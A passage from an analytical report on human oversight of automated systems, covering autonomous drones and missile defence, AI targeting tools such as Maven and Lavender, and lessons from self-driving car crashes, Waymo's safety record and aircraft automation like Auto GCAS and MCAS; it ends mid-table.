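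Ukraine has worked on similar systems. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew with no video or connection to an operator. He said "everything it sees will be killed", and that drones sent afterwards to inspect the area found the quadcopters had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that his statements are the only evidence for these deaths. His account is therefore unconfirmed, and someone in the drone industry may gain from such a story.

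Official Ukrainian statements appear to conflict on whether weapons may select targets without human approval. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. In May 2025, when he was minister for digital transformation, he announced the first combat use of a "mother drone" that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. The Kyiv Independent quoted him telling reporters that its AI "independently identifies and selects targets". If that description is accurate, the system would probably comply with the ministry's present rule only if a person still approves each target, which requires a link to the operator.

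### When a person is too slow

The argument from speed applies even when the link works perfectly. Suppose a radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, and tracking and intercepting it take 20 seconds. The table shows how much time a person has left to decide. The last column is for the case where ten missiles or drones arrive together and one person has to approve every shot.

| Speed of the attacker | Time to arrive | Time left to decide | Time per target if ten arrive |
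|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres a second (a slow attack drone) | 400 seconds | 380 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 300 metres a second | 67 seconds | 47 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| 900 metres a second | 22 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

An operator has time to assess a single missile travelling at 300 metres a second, but not much. At 900 metres a second, the operator has two seconds, which is barely enough to notice the alarm, so requiring approval amounts to deciding not to defend. Detecting the faster missile at 40 kilometres would leave 24 seconds, but a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can't see a missile flying 5 metres above the water until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it.

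An operator who could respond quickly enough to one drone may be overwhelmed by many at once. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every interception in a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. Its example is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. That design appears to conflict with the ministry's rule that a person must verify targets in the final stage of interception.

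The case for delegating decisions to machines is weaker against slow drones than against fast missiles. Russia launched 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine on 13 and 14 May 2026, and Ukraine's air force, which has an interest in a high figure, said it had shot down or suppressed 94% of them. The Kyiv Independent credits more than 300 of those to the Sting, an interceptor that it groups with piloted first-person-view drones. People could evidently still do much of this work, though it takes many pilots. Averaged over the two days, this was about one drone every two minutes for the whole country, but the difficulty comes when dozens converge on one city at once.

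Even against missiles, firing faster leaves less time to discover that the target is something else. Patriot's software would probably have corrected its misclassification of the British Tornado if the crew had waited. An automatic system with the same bad criteria could have fired sooner. The case for delegation is therefore strongest when there are only seconds to act, few friendly aircraft are nearby and the defended area is small, as with the Phalanx on a warship. With 47 seconds and one missile, a person should usually have the chance to refuse to fire.

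### Do the arguments cover a search for people?

Neither argument is a strong reason to send a machine over an area to find and kill people. A drone that can circle a village for half an hour doesn't have to act within seconds. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second moves only 30 metres in the 20 seconds an operator takes to check the picture. Waiting may let a soldier reach cover, but that is much less serious than a missile hitting a ship.

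Jamming is a better reason for letting a drone attack on its own, because without a link nobody can approve the attack. But losing the link doesn't by itself justify going ahead, since the drone could turn back or strike a fixed military target that people chose before launch. Last-stage guidance is less of a problem, because a person has already looked at the target and decided to hit it. When a drone searches for its own target, the software has to make the operator's judgement, and losing the link doesn't make it any better at doing so.

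That judgement is hard because civilians may greatly outnumber soldiers, and then even a low error rate can put many civilians among the targets. Suppose a drone searches a district with 20 soldiers and 1,000 civilians, and its software recognises 90% of the soldiers but mistakes 2% of the civilians for soldiers. It would pick out 18 soldiers and 20 civilians, so more than half of its targets would be people it should never attack.

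Developers may try to solve this by training software to look for weapons. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that Russian systems can recognise a soldier by his weapon, and that Ukraine doesn't yet use this on a large scale. RT has an interest in advertising Russian superiority, and Beskrestnov may want to alarm his government into acting. Even if the claim is true, police officers and hunters also carry rifles, and a wounded soldier who can no longer fight may still have one beside him. Software that doesn't look for weapons could do worse. Elliot Winter's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, published by JURIST, quotes a warning by the State of Palestine that a system might associate "all military-aged males with combatancy".

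The strongest argument for letting machines search for targets concerns a stretch of front that civilians have left, where an outnumbered army is losing operators, its drones can't keep a link, and almost anyone moving on the enemy's side is a soldier. The argument is a serious one, and these conditions may have existed where Ukraine reportedly ran its test. But it depends mostly on the area being empty of civilians, as did the argument for the sentry gun in the Korean Demilitarized Zone. Somebody has to know that the area is still empty when the drone arrives, and soldiers trying to surrender would remain at risk. A drone without a receiver also can't be called back if a family returns for its belongings, so any limits have to be right before launch.

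### When both sides delegate

A fast automated defence protects its owner, but two fast automated forces can endanger each other in ways neither side intended. For example, two fleets of armed drones might patrol opposite sides of a strait, each with orders to shoot back at anything that fires. If one drone mistakes a flare for a missile launch and shoots at the ship that released it, the other side's drones return fire two seconds later, and the first side's drones respond to that. With every drone following its orders, the fleets exchange ten rounds of fire in 20 seconds.

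People could hardly intervene in time. The ceasefire order in the Gettysburg's strike group took almost five minutes. At two seconds a move, the drones in the strait could make almost 150 moves in that time.

The danger depends on what the machines may shoot at. A system that only destroys incoming missiles doesn't kill anyone on the other side, and by preventing damage it may give leaders more time to find out what happened. A system that automatically attacks the ship or battery that launched the missile can turn one false alarm into a battle. Interception should therefore be delegated more readily than retaliation. But interception can also kill people if the system misidentifies a crewed aircraft as a missile, as Patriot did.

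No war is confirmed to have started this way, so the evidence is indirect. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. A single wargame is only suggestive, because its designers decide how the machines behave.

Fast programs have already reacted to one another in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated selling helped drive American share prices down hundreds of points within minutes. The fall in an important futures market stopped after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, and prices then recovered. The exchange could impose a pause because every trade went through its system. Two hostile forces share no such system, and whichever stops shooting first risks losing its weapons if the other continues.

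## Does a person command when software proposes the targets?

Most targeting software runs in a headquarters and doesn't fire weapons. It searches sensor data for possible targets, and may rank them and suggest a weapon for each. An officer then orders or refuses the strike. The officer's link to the weapon usually works and the target often isn't moving, so neither jamming nor speed forces anyone to give up the decision. The risk is that the officer formally makes the decision, but the software determines most of what it is based on.

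### From sensor feeds to an order

Maven Smart System, the main American example, is a platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other feeds on a single map. In 2024 the U.S. command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The table shows how a target moves through the system.

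| Step | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video | Checks the label |
| Choosing a target | Displays the detections | Selects one |
| Matching a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Picks one |
| Striking | Passes on the order | Gives the order |
| Assessing | Shows video of the result | Judges the damage |

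A person acts at every step, but as with the sentry gun, nobody gets an alert about anything the software misses.

Maven also includes a large language model, which answers questions in ordinary language and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, that model was Anthropic's Claude. President Trump had just told federal agencies to phase Claude out after a contract dispute. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

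Maven has spread quickly. A Pentagon official said in September that it had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Every American regional command uses it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The Marine Corps widened its licence on 1 October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026), and by late November the Coast Guard was pursuing it too (Harper, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026). Many of these users presumably plan or analyse and never propose a strike.

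Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to show soldiers in Donbas what was in front of them. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Delta now combines drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots. It helps units tell friend from foe and keep their drones out of one another's way. By mid-2026 it was the shared software layer for a force with around 400 types of drone.

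In a typical Ukrainian drone strike, a commander still decides whether to attack. CSIS doesn't describe Delta as ranking targets or choosing weapons, so Delta is a less clear example than Maven of software that proposes targets. It can still shape the commander's decision. An officer who sees an enemy vehicle on the map needs to know whether a drone filmed it or a villager reported it an hour ago.

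### Minutes per target

Ten analysts working eight hours each have a total of 4,800 minutes a day. They can spend 24 minutes on each target if software proposes 200 a day, but only 2.4 minutes if it proposes 2,000. That is enough time to read an entry but hardly enough to look for evidence against it.

| Targets a day | Minutes each, with ten analysts | Analysts needed for 24 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
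| 200 | 24 | 10 |
| 342 (average in the Iran campaign) | 14 | 17 |
| 1,000 (first day of that campaign) | 4.8 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 2.4 | 100 |

The two middle rows use real numbers of targets. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and according to CSIS, they struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The number of analysts is hypothetical, because the Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed the strikes.

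These volumes don't prove that the review was hasty. Fifty analysts, a tiny fraction of Maven's users, could have spent 24 minutes on each of the first day's targets. Planners may also have studied many fixed sites long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, calls the time operators have to review each target "exceedingly small" but gives no figure (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

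However, armed forces buy such software partly so that they need fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a U.S. Army corps using Maven, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of this reduction in staff could be harmless, because staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven.

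If that split held for the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people together spent as much time on analysis as 60 people doing nothing else. Even if Maven had removed all the collecting, a cell of 20 would have a third as much time for judgement. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection and may not fit that cell, but the calculation is still a reason to doubt CSIS's claim that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". CSIS's evidence is about speed and staffing, and it comes from an exercise, where choosing a wrong target kills nobody.

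### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed account of rushed review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023 and April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described two Israeli systems in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender marks people.

Abraham's account of Lavender relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Officers could lengthen the list by lowering the score required to be on it.

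According to these sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved it for wide use. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that it was a man, and said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Confirming that a target was male would have caught almost none of these errors, because it can't distinguish a militant from a male relative. Ten analysts could get through the list in under three working days at 20 seconds per person, but would need 185 working days at 24 minutes per person.

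The 10% figure is uncertain. It would change whenever officers moved the threshold, and if the people checking the sample used the same intelligence files as the software, they would have missed any errors in those files. The figure also covers only whether a person belonged to an armed group, not whether an attack on him was lawful or who else was in the house.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of people it could attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Whether analysts did so matters more than whether Lavender is called a database or a targeting system. The military described its rules and the officers described what they did, so they could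 both be telling the truth if units ignored the rules in the first weeks. The officers are the only source for the 37,000 names, the error rate and the 20 seconds.

The Gospel's existence is better established, because the Israeli military described it on its own website. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that such a machine had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas the army used to find about 50 a year. He said forces attacked half of the machine's targets, so someone or something was still filtering the list. The military said it wanted the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification to match completely. Such agreement is a poor measure of success, because the experiments on automation bias suggest that people can also match a machine by deferring to it.

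### What is known about the software in Iran

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws partly on Bloomberg, says officials insist that Maven doesn't independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide on strikes. These statements are compatible only if "select" means giving final approval.

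Nobody outside the military can tell how often Maven's detections were wrong in this war, because no error rate is public. An earlier strike shows that accurate detections can matter too. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the men inside as farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

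The U.S. military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people then mistook for a threat. A more accurate detector would not have helped him, though one that missed the vehicle might have.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017. This is evidence against the promise that AI would make strikes safer, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes in the campaign.

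### What is known about the target data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, 120 of them children, while Klare reports more than 170. The American military's preliminary finding was that a targeting mistake caused a Tomahawk cruise missile to hit the school, according to Channels TV (2026), citing the New York Times. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the school stood on the inner edge of a Revolutionary Guard site, and Bloomberg reported that American databases still listed the location as a Guard facility.

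An outdated record can cause such a strike without any AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis said AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make that kind of error faster.

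It isn't established whether Maven proposed the school or only displayed a target that people had entered earlier. O'Connor says media reports blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The government hasn't formally accepted blame. Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press story. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

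The changes the military made after Minab are the best evidence of a weakness in the software. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes so that Maven can re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. This suggests that Maven previously did these things badly or not at all. Lacking such checks is a different fault from making a false detection, and Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

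Maven still can't correct the official intelligence databases. If it flags a school that a database lists as a barracks, somebody has to change the record, or the same wrong entry can reach another planner.

### The case for calling the software a weapon

CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software like this should itself count as a weapon system. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the human does, not on what the weapon is made of, but people apply it mainly to physical weapons. CSIS thinks that software which assigns targets and directs drones to them will soon do both without a person's approval. If the rules cover only the drone, the software that makes the lethal decision isn't subject to the testing and accountability they require.

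CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. But the same paper urges the Pentagon to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is learning from every engagement.

The proposal is unclear about whether it would cover Maven. Its definition would exclude Maven as officials describe it, because an officer orders each strike. But CSIS also says the rules would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include Maven and perhaps a program that schedules ammunition deliveries.

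### The case for calling it a decision aid

American and Israeli officials take the opposing view, that such software informs a decision and a person makes it. Commanders have always worked from lists that others prepared. Nobody calls an intelligence officer a weapon for recommending a bridge as a target, and the commander who bombs it can't escape blame by pointing to the recommendation. Calling the software a weapon might weaken commanders' responsibility by giving them something else to blame.

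This view also rightly holds leaders responsible for the choice of aims. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein thinks leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of their strikes for victory. If so, the failure was one of command, and reclassifying Maven would not fix it.

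But the comparison with an intelligence officer holds only if the commander can find out why a target is on the software's list in a similar way. A commander can ask an officer why a bridge is on the list and what else the staff considered. When software ranks the targets, the explanation may be in the model's training or in a threshold that somebody set months ago.

### What the officer can't see

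Suppose software ranks 5,000 sites and lists the top 200 as targets. An officer spends 24 minutes on each, correctly finds that all 200 are military targets, and approves them. One is a bridge in the middle of a town. Destroying a second bridge, in open country, would cut the same supply road, but the software ranked that bridge 201st because it is slightly farther from the nearest aircraft.

The officer was right about everything on the list. But the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. The officer couldn't make that choice without knowing about the second bridge.

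The decision-aid view is right that the officer decided to bomb the bridge in the town. But nobody decided to prefer it to the other bridge unless a commander had chosen the ranking rule and understood what it would do. A commander who tells staff to favour crossings outside towns, and has someone test that the software does so, commands the choice of which sites to leave out as well as which to strike. If an engineer made distance the main criterion and no commander knew, the officer can veto any of the 200 proposed strikes but has no say over the 4,800 sites the software left out.

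CSIS's definition doesn't cover this case either, because the officer intervenes before every attack. It would apply if somebody removed the approval step, even though the software would still leave out the same bridge. CSIS's broader wording would cover the software now, but it would also cover almost everything else.

People cannot review everything the software leaves out. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. An analyst could feasibly check a sample, since reviewing fifty of the 4,800 unlisted sites, at 24 minutes each, would take 20 hours. But if 1% of the unlisted sites should have been listed, a sample of fifty would have only about a 40% chance of including even one of them.

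Minab probably involved a different version of the same problem. If the target list had the site listed as a Guard facility, an officer could have approved the entry without knowing that children were inside. More time per target would have helped only if the officer had used it to check the entry against other information.

A narrower rule than CSIS's would deal with both cases. Armed forces could apply the tests and legal reviews they use for weapons to any software that names targets or filters which ones an officer sees. They could still treat a strike that an officer approves as the officer's decision. The tests would need to measure what the software leaves out as well as what it proposes. The rule would cover Maven but not the ammunition scheduler.

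## What do driverless cars and automated aircraft show?

Road and airline accidents are much better documented than air strikes, because independent investigators recover the vehicle's data and publish what the machine detected and what the machine and the person each did. Researchers can use these records to compare machines that assist a person, machines that a person watches, and machines that work alone.

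Cars come in all three forms. Automatic emergency braking assists a driver who is otherwise in control. In partial automation, or Level 2, the car steers and sets its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. At Level 4 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and nobody supervises it.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency.

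The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, had the car's data and a video of the operator. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detects Herzberg by radar and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
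| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Labels her a bicycle; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

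The car's laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras detected Herzberg early enough. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to act, but the software didn't warn her that the pause had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software didn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

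When the one-second pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 times gravity on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Even if the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, full braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 15 mph.

Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but the simulations suggest that an ordinary driver aid would have protected Herzberg better than the more ambitious system that replaced it.

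The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent such complacency. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

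Uber's design relied on the operator to handle the cases the software could not, but it gave her only a fifth of a second's warning.

### Drivers who stop watching

Uber's operator had three weeks of training. Buyers of partly automated cars have the same duty to watch but usually get much less training. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from 2024 in which Fords using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, although both times the car ahead had just swerved around the stationary vehicle.

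Ford's cars have a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. In the San Antonio crash, the driver kept looking at the car's central screen, and each brief glance at the road reset the distraction alert's timer. In Philadelphia, where the driver was also speeding and impaired, the camera system couldn't tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone in the same line of sight. The monitor measured where the driver's eyes pointed, which is a poor measure of whether she had noticed the stopped cars. NTSB (2026) called for federal performance standards for such monitors, and for cars to record data in crashes, which no federal rule requires.

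Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also needs a supervising driver, has shown a different weakness in its complete reliance on cameras. In March 2026 the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported on nine incidents in glare, dust or other poor visibility, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either didn't detect that its cameras were impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

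These findings are provisional. NHTSA has moved to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million Teslas, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). NHTSA (2026) listed six more incidents for that analysis, and a separate NHTSA investigation concerns traffic violations. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) drew on partly redacted federal records to report further deaths, but a system can be engaged during a crash without causing it.

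These investigations show that the loss of awareness found in laboratories also occurs on roads, and that a late alert doesn't restore it. They don't show that partial automation is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they examine crashes and not the miles people drove without crashing.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles that way in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault.

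| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | -96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | -48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | -93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | -97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | -82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | -86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | -82% |
| All injury crashes | About 1,024 | About 183 | -82% |

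Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. The table doesn't show how often the Waymo was the car that was hit, but even a perfect driver can do little about being struck from behind. Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them the Uber car was struck from behind.

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, about 3 compared with an expected 58. A count of three is small enough for chance to matter. Waymo calculates its error bars with a standard method for counts of rare events, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the underlying average number of crashes. If the benchmark is exact, this corresponds to a reduction of about 85% to 99%. The range for all injury crashes is much narrower, about 79% to 85%.

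Those intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark, which Waymo's researchers built from police reports and mileage data. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury figures, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

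Waymo stands to gain from the result, but it publishes its data for others to check, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has also studied Waymo's cars independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million miles up to 2024. It also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

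The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes in different years, but Waymo's result also depends heavily on the accuracy of its San Francisco benchmark, which is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.5 in Los Angeles.

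A more basic limitation is that Waymo is compared with the average across all human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars with few safety features. Being safer than that average matters for public safety, but it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car, or than a professional taxi driver. The comparison also includes no driving in snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day.

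The record also covers only Waymo. Its competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record isn't evidence of how safe Tesla's Cybercabs are, a few of which began carrying paying passengers in September 2026. The Cybercabs have no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla certified them.

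### When the car needs an answer

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but remote human assistants help them. Suppose a car reaches a street where cones block one lane and a worker is waving. The car sends its camera views to an assistant with a question, such as whether the left lane is open. The assistant answers or suggests a path. The car's software then decides whether the suggestion is safe to follow and does all the steering and braking.

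With remote assistance, a lost or slow connection delays an answer but doesn't leave a moving car without a driver, as it could with remote driving. Unlike the operator in Tempe, the assistant doesn't have to notice a problem without an alert. The weakness is that the software has to recognise that it needs help. Uber's software did not do so with Herzberg until the last 1.2 seconds, too late for a remote assistant to answer.

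Remote assistance lets one person support many cars as long as requests are rare and arrive at different times. If each car needs 30 seconds of help an hour, an assistant who is busy 70% of the time can support 84 cars. But if the traffic lights fail across a city and every car needs 30 seconds of help every five minutes, those 84 cars produce 42 minutes of work every five minutes. Something similar happened during a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests about dark traffic lights and some blocked the road while they waited.

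### An automatic pull-up

An aircraft can't stop and wait for an answer. Fighter pilots sometimes black out in a hard turn, or concentrate so closely on a target that they fly into the ground. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. Air Combat Command, which runs the U.S. Air Force's fighter units, specifies that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing a crash. Pilots would soon have switched off a system that interrupted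 attacks or landings.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) can pull an aircraft up without the pilot's approval, which an unconscious pilot couldn't give. A conscious pilot can override the manoeuvre, as Defence Blog notes. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who blacked out in an F-16 and lived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

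The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, and the counts omit unnecessary activations and crashes it failed to prevent. But the individual saves are persuasive, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has almost no other way to survive.

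### The software that kept pushing down

Boeing also designed software to protect pilots from a dangerous flight condition. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up, especially at a high angle of attack (a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose back down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack.

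On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its counterpart on the other side. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots raised it using switches on the control wheel, but about five seconds after they finished, MCAS pushed it down again. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots didn't fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

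Each time the pilots made a correction, the software reset and could act again. Each command from the software moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, according to the American aviation regulator's review (FAA, 2020). Several commands in a row could therefore push the nose down harder than the pilots could pull it up with the control column.

Pilots could disable MCAS with two cutout switches. A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, used the switches and landed safely. But the switches also cut the electric power that pilots normally use to move the stabilizer. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew apparently used them while the stabilizer was still pushing the nose strongly down. The flight data suggest that someone later switched the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and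 the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The Lion Air pilots had little chance of recognising the cause. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by The Independent, found that the aircraft manuals and pilot training contained no information about MCAS. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in MCAS and respond at once. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but didn't reproduce the other symptoms of a bad sensor. In the real emergencies, these included a stall warning that shook the captain's control column and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Because Boeing expected a prompt response, it didn't rate the hazard as catastrophic, and AIN (2020) reports that this rating led its engineers to rely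 on one sensor.

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Navigation data and a terrain map | One angle sensor | Two angle sensors that must agree |
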